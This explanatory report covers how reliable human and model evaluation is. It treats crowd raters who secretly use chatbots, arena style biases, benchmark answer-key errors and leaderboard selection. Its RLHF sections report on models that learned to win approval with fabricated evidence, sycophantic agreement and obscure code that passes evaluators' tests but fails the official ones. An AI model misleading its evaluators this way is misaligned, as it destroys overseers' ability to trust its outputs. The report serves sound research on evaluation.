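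In the pronoun study, the raters may have been right to depart from the instructions. Hartmann had told them to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many labelled them generic, which fits the rule that statements about all members of a group are generic. Language models tended to follow the instruction as written. Hartmann later revised the categories because the raters' comments had shown that the scheme was inconsistent. Accepting "generic" on the three affected comments would have raised the average of the 20 best raters only from 78.5 to 79.7 percent.

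All three causes can be at work in one study. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, spent a semester teaching 24 linguistics students to label sentences in TED talks that expressed an emotion, a judgement of someone's behaviour or an assessment of a thing. Two students labelled each talk, and a senior researcher labelled a sample of 440 sentences. Agreement was low for many subjects. The researchers blame limited English, unfamiliar topics and fatigue, but also their own guidelines, which told students to label the overall meaning of a sentence but didn't specify whether to count what it merely implied. For example, when a speaker said that biologists got "furious" because there was "absolutely" no evidence for life elsewhere, one student labelled the emotion and the other labelled the remark about evidence. The guidelines had no rule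 for choosing between them.

This study also shows why agreement among non-experts is not enough to establish their accuracy. The students agreed with each other most about which sentences were evaluative when the talks were about entertainment. But agreement on those talks was among the lowest once the comparison included the senior researcher's labels, apparently because the students had made the same mistakes.

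### Language models among the raters

These comparisons assume that the paid raters did the work themselves. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise texts, and estimated from writing style and keystroke records that 33 to 46 percent of them had used a language model.

Later estimates of language model use among crowd workers vary widely and depend heavily on the recruitment website. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a questionnaire about drones and privacy and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected that over 80 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with under 10 percent on Prolific. All respondents had approval ratings above 98 percent. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but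 made the answers worse.

Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and their count would include people who used a model only to tidy up grammar. Their figure also differs from that of a survey they cite, in which 34 percent of participants admitted to using a model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that automatic classifiers, behavioural signs and self-reports give different estimates.

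All these figures concern written answers. A rater who marks a model's answers usually just clicks "correct" or "incorrect", and the click doesn't show whether the verdict came from a chatbot. The rates above are therefore a reason for concern about evaluation labels, but not an estimate of how many of those labels are affected.

Researchers who hire crowd workers know that some submit answers written by language models, but often can't detect it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, 58 of them to evaluate model output. Forty-four had seen answers they believed a language model had written. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. The usual clues were a machine-like style and very fast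 completion. Most of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them without marking them.

Attention checks do little to distinguish careful raters from careless ones who use a chatbot, because the checks catch people who don't read, and a language model always processes the whole text. Two of the models that Schmidtová and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, detected the misplacement of the Hudson River in Dubai, which most of the workers had missed.

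A program could also fill in the whole form. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Westwood as evidence that language model responses can pass standard quality checks. Xu and Malkin found no sign of fully automated respondents in their 2025 data. They then tried the questionnaire on three companies' agents, which are programs that operate a web browser for a user. The agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer a survey meant for people. These refusals offer some protection against casual misuse, but they depend on how companies build their products.

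### What a copied verdict does to a score

Researchers collect human labels partly because they expect people's mistakes to be largely independent of those made by the model under test. A rater who copies a language model's judgment removes that independence.

The rater in the running example passed 78 percent of a model's answers when 80 percent were right. Suppose the questions are true-or-false, and the rater asks a chatbot to judge a random 400 of the 1,000 answers. If the chatbot runs on the model under test and answers each question the same way again, it will approve all 400. The rater passes 78 percent of the other 600, or 468, so the model scores 86.8 percent.

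Now suppose that the same rater marks a second model, which is also right on 80 percent of the questions but makes its mistakes independently of the first. The rater again passes 468 of the 600 answers they read. The chatbot and the second model are both right on 64 percent of questions and both wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. The chatbot therefore approves 272 of the remaining 400 answers, and the second model scores 74 percent. The two models are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 12.8 points. Hiring more raters would not close the gap if they all consulted the same chatbot.

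Copying also undermines studies that use people to check an LLM judge. If a judge agrees with people's own verdicts 70 percent of the time, and 40 percent of the supposedly human labels come from that same judge, the measured agreement will be 82 percent. Donhauser and colleagues, who compared people with a language model, forbade outside help but acknowledge that they could not rule out some raters using a model anyway.

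Copied labels are not necessarily less accurate. On the biomedical abstracts, a worker who pasted in GPT-4's answers would have outperformed nearly everyone else. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that such help may do little harm on factual tasks. The copied labels would be better for training a classifier to sort abstracts, but they would be worthless for testing whether GPT-4 sorts them correctly, because GPT-4 would score close to 100 percent whatever mistakes it made.

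### Where non-experts do well

Non-experts come closest to experts when the choice is simple and the options are fixed. Donhauser and colleagues tested this with two versions of their restaurant task. In the easier one, raters chose a category and a sentiment from short lists. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words that named the thing under review. Crowd workers, students and Google's language model Gemma 3 each labelled the same 1,000 sentences, with three people or five model runs per sentence. A doctoral student experienced in the task revised an existing set of expert labels. The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experienced raters had labelled.

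| Source of labels | Agreement within the group, easier task | Agreement within the group, harder task | Trained model's score, easier task | Trained model's score, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The scores in the table are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. On the easier task, it scored almost as well when trained on crowd labels as when trained on expert ones. On the harder task, it scored six points lower with crowd labels, and one of the other models scored nearly 13 points lower. Gemma 3's labels were almost perfectly self-consistent on both tasks, but they were no better for training than the students' labels. These scores measure how useful the labels were for training, which is not quite the same as their accuracy,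 because a model can learn the right pattern from labels with scattered mistakes.

Individual non-experts can also be very accurate. One of the seven students in the pronoun study was right 95.7 percent of the time, more often than any language model Hartmann tested. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 percent of the time, and no model exceeded 90 percent on the comments this student labelled. The student's score was partly due to luck, since it was the highest of 73 and was based on fewer than 50 comments. Kimi K3 beat the other 72 people, as well as the majority vote of the students and self-described language experts, which was right on 86.2 percent of the comments. A research team that can identify its best raters in advance would still do much better than the averages suggest.

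A crowd can be worth hiring even when a model is more accurate overall. On the biomedical abstracts, the best crowd labels were slightly more accurate than GPT-4's for findings, but less accurate for every other category. When He and colleagues added GPT-4 to the crowd as one more worker, the combined labels were right 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 83.6 percent for GPT-4 alone. The gain came from the crowd and GPT-4 making different mistakes, so it would be lost if workers secretly copied GPT-4's answers.

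On the hotel advertisements, GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few. Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that neither crowd workers nor the models could yet be trusted with the task. Those models are now old, so the finding may not hold for newer ones.

Experts may not be the right authority on some questions. If the aim is to learn whether a reply made someone feel understood, that person's own answer is the one to predict. In one of Kumar and colleagues' four collections, the people who had described their troubles also rated the responses they received. The non-expert crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of the nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people who received the responses may both simply have been generous, which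 would make their ratings look alike without any real insight on the crowd's part.

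## What raters reward in place of correctness

A rater who cannot check an answer still has to give a verdict, and often relies on what is easy to see, such as the answer's length or how confident it sounds. Many raters respond to these cues in the same way, so the resulting errors are systematic. They favor models that write longer, neater or more confident answers. In the earlier example, Model B ranked above the more accurate Model A because its writing was persuasive.

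### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone on raters. They gave five language models the same kinds of request, such as summarising a news article or explaining how to do something. They instructed the models to sound cautious and unsure in some cases, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Workers from Prolific, who never saw these instructions, marked the errors in each answer. Since the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves.

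| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd rated the authoritative answers most accurate and the cautious ones least accurate, while the researchers ranked the groups in the opposite order. Even if every error the crowd marked was real, the crowd's true negative rate, q (the share of faulty answers it caught), was at most about 57 percent in the cautious group, 21 percent in the ordinary group and 9 percent in the authoritative group.

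The researchers' percentages are rough, since each is based on about a dozen faulty answers, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Their length helps explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd found more.

Inattention doesn't explain the result well. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different request, and workers scored these below the genuine answers more than 97 percent of the time. But the workers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression of an answer seems to have made them more likely to think its facts were wrong. When other workers gave each answer a single score for quality, a refusal to answer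 lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

### Fluent writing

Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had language models write answers with deliberate flaws, then asked crowd workers, experts and other language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than grammatical ones because a fluent reader must also know the fact or look it up.

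Long words and technical terms are a weaker cue. Hosking and colleagues also told models to write as if to a child or in technical language. The crowd found factual errors in 5.1 percent of the simple answers and 4.4 percent of the technical ones, a negligible difference. The researchers found errors in 25.0 percent of the simple answers and 18.6 percent of the technical ones, so the technical answers may have been more accurate, and the crowd gave them little credit for it.

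### Length and formatting

In *RSI Arena* (2026), people compared chat answers from ten models. In the 999 votes where they chose a winner between answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72 percent of the time. This figure is not adjusted for other differences between the answers, so longer answers may win because they look thorough, because they are thorough, or because the better models also write more.

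In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tried to separate these explanations using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's public arena. Their regression controls for which models wrote the two answers and estimates how an answer's odds of winning change with each feature of its text. They report each change in odds for a difference of one standard deviation between the two answers, which is roughly a typical difference.

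More bold text was associated with 27 percent higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 56–44 one. But answers with more bold text also tend to be longer and have more headings and lists. The figure fell to 19 percent when the regression included other formatting, and to 11 percent when it also included length and language. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17 percent higher odds. Greater length added only 8 percent overall, but 45 percent when answers were short and 6 percent when they were already long. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that raters liked longer answers until the answers became repetitive.

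Raters do not always prefer longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), where people judged role-playing replies, the longer reply won only 51 percent of the time. The replies were short, and the raters applied detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. Any of these conditions could explain the result, since the study did not vary them separately.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether it comes from the human preferences that developers use for training. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset published by Anthropic, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and used a regression to predict the human choices from those features. No single feature changed a reply's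 chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though they also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues then ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and a reply that agreed with it convincingly. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no view of their own to defend in the conversation. Their mistakes came from failing to tell a sound argument from a plausible false one, rather than from a preference for being agreed with.

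On Arena, the voter is usually the person who made the claim that the replies address. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares votes from Arena with two datasets from paid raters. A language model scored every reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. In Arena's data, voters preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8 percent, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the rest, the two replies scored the same. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's dataset, where crowd workers judged requests as if they had written them, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to study differences in values.

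Arena raters favoured agreeable replies by 14.2 points when the user made a valid factual claim, where agreeing is not an error, and by 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, where a good reply would have objected. On the same kind of invalid claim, raters in Anthropic's dataset favoured agreement by 3.4 points, while those in Community Alignment favoured the reply that pushed back by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not always favour agreement and that their preference depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked to judge. The comparison is observational, so an agreeable reply may have won for some other reason, such as coming from a better model.

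### How arenas adjust for style

Public arenas now try to correct their rankings for some of these preferences. The correction builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena fits as a logistic regression. Each AI model has a coefficient β, the logarithm of its strength, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The regression finds the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. Arenas usually rescale them so that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of about 120 points then means two-to-one odds.

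In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, added style to the equation:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)).

For length, z is (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), rescaled to have a standard deviation of one. Dividing by the total makes a gap of 20 tokens (pieces of words) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Headings, bold text and lists each have their own z and γ. The regression can estimate γ separately from the models' own coefficients because a model's answers are longer than its opponent's in some contests and shorter in others. It can then leave the effect of length on votes out of a model's estimated strength.

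LMSYS estimated the coefficient γ at 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each kind of formatting. A model whose answers were always one standard deviation longer than those of an otherwise equal model would win 56 percent of votes and be rated about 43 points higher. Adjusting for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

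Formatting seems to matter more on recent arenas. In RSI Arena, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17), and bold text also outweighed length on Compar:IA. These sites have different users and models, so the change may not reflect a shift in raters' taste. Style adjustments have also become larger. In RSI Arena, the adjustment narrowed the range of the ten models' ratings from 365 points to 208. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

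### What the adjustment cannot remove

An adjusted ranking that looks more plausible is not necessarily a better guide to ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven benchmarks that do not depend on votes. If formatting had only distracted voters, the adjusted ranking should have matched the benchmarks better. It matched all seven slightly worse, though every difference was small enough to be due to chance. On the broadest measure, an index from Epoch AI covering 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.72 before the adjustment for formatting and 0.70 after it. The index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so this comparison could not test the largest changes.

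γ measures the effect of everything that correlates with length, including content. An answer to a mathematics question may be longer because it shows the working, and an adjustment that penalises its length then removes some of the quality along with any bias. LMSYS gives a similar example and acknowledges that its analysis is observational. According to Zilinskas and colleagues, only an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content the same could separate quality from bias.

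The adjustment also covers only what the operators measure. After LMArena noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and a five-level sentiment score. LMArena again warns that positive sentiment and answer quality may be related. None of these features captures whether an answer endorses a user's mistaken claim or confidently states a falsehood. If two answers have the same length and layout, and voters can't see that one is wrong, the adjustment doesn't correct their votes.

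### How far to trust the votes

Arena votes are not random. In a review of 100 contests from *Search Arena* (2025), an arena for models that search the web, three experts agreed with the users' choices 68 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. *Search Arena* treats a vote as a record of the user's preference and does not claim that the preferred answer was correct.

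Comparisons between models are more stable than verdicts on a single model. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share who said "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Yet in 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

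The likely reason is that better models raised people's expectations. A company that asks raters whether answers are acceptable could therefore see a model's score fall from one month to the next even though the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues suggest having raters judge a few unchanged models in every period and using those verdicts to correct the other verdicts. This removed most of the drift in their data.

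A leaderboard can be unstable even when the preference between two models is stable. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which dropping a handful of votes could change which model came first. Developers can also choose what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that one company tested 27 private versions before a release, and that companies could withdraw scores they did not like. If 27 equally good versions each had a rating with a standard error of 5 points, the highest-rated one would look about 10 points better than it was.

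LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so that companies cannot simply report their best test result. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a company could still release whichever version had scored highest. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena also disputed several figures. It put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9 percent instead of 8.8 percent, and said that a claimed gain of over 100 points from private testing rested on numbers unrelated to Arena.

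Neither correction shows how much private testing helps. If the released version is rated with new votes, they will gradually correct a rating that was high by luck, but not an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes, since the new voters are likely to share those tastes.

### When style should count

Style is part of what people want from a chatbot. Headings help readers find things, and a friendly explanation may be easier to learn from than a terse one. For a company choosing an assistant to draft emails or suggest recipes, the raw ranking is more useful than one adjusted for style, because the adjustment would remove information about what its customers like.

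The argument is weaker when the user can't tell whether an answer is right. Someone who prefers a confident reply about drug doses presumably believes the doses are correct, and would change their vote if they learned otherwise. Adjusting for bold text does not correct a preference based on that kind of mistake.

First impressions may also be a poor guide to what people want over longer use. On Compar:IA, bold text was associated with 16 percent higher odds of winning in votes cast after one exchange, but only 3 percent higher odds in votes cast after several. The advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who voted later may have been different people or had different needs. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which at least shows readers how much a model's position depends on presentation.

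### What happens when models train on approval

Training can amplify the bias that raters' weaknesses introduce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to imitate human verdicts, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process favours whatever raters approve, including wrong answers that they fail to catch.

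Suppose the rater from the running example, who passes 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, grades a model that is right 80 percent of the time on every question. If the model rewrites each answer until the rater approves it, its measured score becomes 100 percent. Its true score also rises, to 92.3 percent (720 of every 780 approved answers), because the rater approves right answers more often than wrong ones. But the rater has passed every wrong answer that remains, so q is now zero.

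When the model can't answer a question at all, selecting among its drafts doesn't improve accuracy, but it raises the chance of approval. If the model writes four wrong drafts and the rater has an independent 30 percent chance of passing each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Keeping an approved draft whenever there is one therefore lowers q from 0.70 to 0.24.

A second rater may catch a wrong answer that the first approved through a momentary lapse, but probably not one that sounds authoritative. Selecting answers by many raters' judgments therefore tends to favor wrong answers that the raters misjudge in the same way.

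Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 replies to each of a set of misconceptions, under an instruction to agree with the user, and kept the reply that the reward model behind Claude 2 scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the chosen replies endorsed the falsehood. A perfect judge would have chosen such a reply about 25 percent of the time, because in those cases no truthful reply was available.

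### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval.

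The researchers trained small language models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried one reward model that imitated human verdicts on similar arguments and another that learned from Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually checked a program with only two or three simple tests.

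Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and ten students with experience in the programming language Python judged the programs. They had 3 minutes for each reading answer and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, which gave them a reason to be careful. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

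| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column is the false positive rate, or 1 − q, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators in the first row went from somewhat better than chance at spotting wrong answers to worse than chance. The programming evaluators' q fell from 0.70, the same as that of the rater in the running example, to 0.52. If that rater's q fell by as much, the score of a model that was still right on 80 percent of answers would rise from 78 to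 81.6 percent.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain their mistakes. Most evaluators (between 71 and 90 percent, depending on the task and reward) made more mistakes after the model's training. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

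The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the reading task, the original and trained models both invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing, and its arguments were less likely to contradict themselves. On the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones.

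### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reading task had been close to impossible. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut each one to 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, this removed the information needed to choose the right answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases, so the language model could do little but guess. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

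Chandna and colleagues first roughly repeated Wen and colleagues' training, using the reward from Arena votes. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model with room for the longer text, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

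The replication covered only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues also found that the training program had truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would be surprised if this accounted for most of the effect on programming.

In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers defend both choices. They say that shortened text is common in widely used training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues respond that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier research it followed had other help checking the arguments.

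The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces convincing wrong answers by default, but it leaves the human measurements intact. Capable evaluators who were trying to be right judged 65 to 70 percent of the trained model's wrong answers on the reading task to be correct, regardless of how the model came to write them. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. Their results suggest that the incentive matters most on questions the model can't answer correctly, which are often the ones non-expert raters find hardest to check. When the model can find the right answer, it can win approval honestly.

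## Errors found in answer keys written by experts

Benchmark builders write an answer key only once, so they can often afford specialists. Specialists avoid many of the mistakes that crowd workers make for lack of knowledge, but they still make errors in long calculations and leave out conditions that a question needs. In audits from 2025 and 2026, reviewers found faults in a sixth to nearly half of the items on several leading benchmarks.

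In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten popular test sets, using models to flag suspicious labels and crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average. Gema and colleagues later re-examined questions from all 57 MMLU subjects to create MMLU-Redux, and found errors in more than half of its virology questions. Land and Bikel (2026) recount in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that both teams showed such errors can change the ranking of models.

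### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that each question that had stumped the leading models also received one to three expert reviews. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. In that time, a reviewer can tell whether a question is clear and suitably difficult, but mostly has to trust the question writer's answer.

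In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research, using human reviewers and AI. It estimated that about 29 percent of the answers were wrong or misleading. Scale AI, which helped organise the exam, then ran its own checks and estimated the error rate at 18 percent.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions. They work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested on the exam. They hired two outside teams of specialists, most with master's degrees or doctorates. In the first stage, specialists judged each question, its answer and the author's explanation separately, and several frontier models attempted the question eight times. In-house experts then weighed the evidence and accepted only the 668 questions for which they had positive reasons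 to think the wording and answer were sound.

In the second stage, the two outside teams independently proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable. Models generated further repairs, and the in-house experts chose among these proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 undecided. The auditors attempted repairs only in mathematics, the sciences and computing, where they could check answers reliably. Many questions in engineering and the humanities therefore stayed undecided and may be sound.

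One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The auditors corrected this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

Another correction is more debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft if both are the same model. The key's answer was slightly less than always, because different hardware routines round numbers differently. The auditors changed it to "always", which is right in theory. But these rounding differences do occur on real hardware, so one could also call the question ambiguous.

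Zhai and colleagues then compared models' scores on the text-only questions before and after the audit. In the table, "repaired" questions are those whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
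| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues put the overall gain at 7 to 10 points. No model overtook another, but some gaps narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7 points to 5, and Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek fell from 5 points to about 2.

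For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26 percent of the gain on the repaired ones. This implies the auditors changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the questions. They revised 46 percent of the exam, so many revisions must have changed only the author's explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

The repaired questions were also easier than the others. The same figures imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40 percent on questions with unchanged wording and answers, compared with 52 percent on the repaired ones. For Grok the figures are about 24 and 43 percent. This is expected of an exam that admits only questions that models fail, since models are also marked wrong on an easy question when its key is wrong. But if the experts leaned towards answers that models had suggested, that would also raise the models' scores on the repaired questions. The unchanged questions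 also include the undecided ones, and wrong keys among those may be lowering the scores.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. A program checks only the final answer, often a whole number. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4.

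Earlier estimates put the share of faulty problems in FrontierMath at 7 to 10 percent. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. The total rose after human reviewers checked the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42 percent of the original 350. Epoch AI removed 14 percent of the Tier 4 problems but fewer than 2 percent of the others, perhaps because Tier 4 problems are the most difficult and therefore harder to repair.

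Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". One wrong sign in a long derivation can change the final number, and correct solutions are then marked wrong. All scores were higher on the corrected version, and the ranking was similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent on the old version.

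Epoch AI had already fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The first had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI could re-mark the models' old answers. The second contained a mistake in the problem itself, so models had to try again, and Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem, which is worth about 2 points. Only the stronger models had a chance to gain from the correction, though this probably did little harm because few weaker models would have solved the problem.

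### Tests that fail working programs

Programming benchmarks usually have tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix a reported fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. It has no access to the tests, and it succeeds only if its code passes all of them. The tests come from the programmers who originally fixed the fault, so the tests may check for details of that particular fix.

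In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove unfair problems from SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 of the problems became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent and progress had slowed. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faulty problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

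The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which does not appear in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too broad and checked behaviour that the description did not specify. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from an update that fixed three.

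The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the full 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. When a model passes a test that a competent programmer would fail, the solution was probably in its training data.

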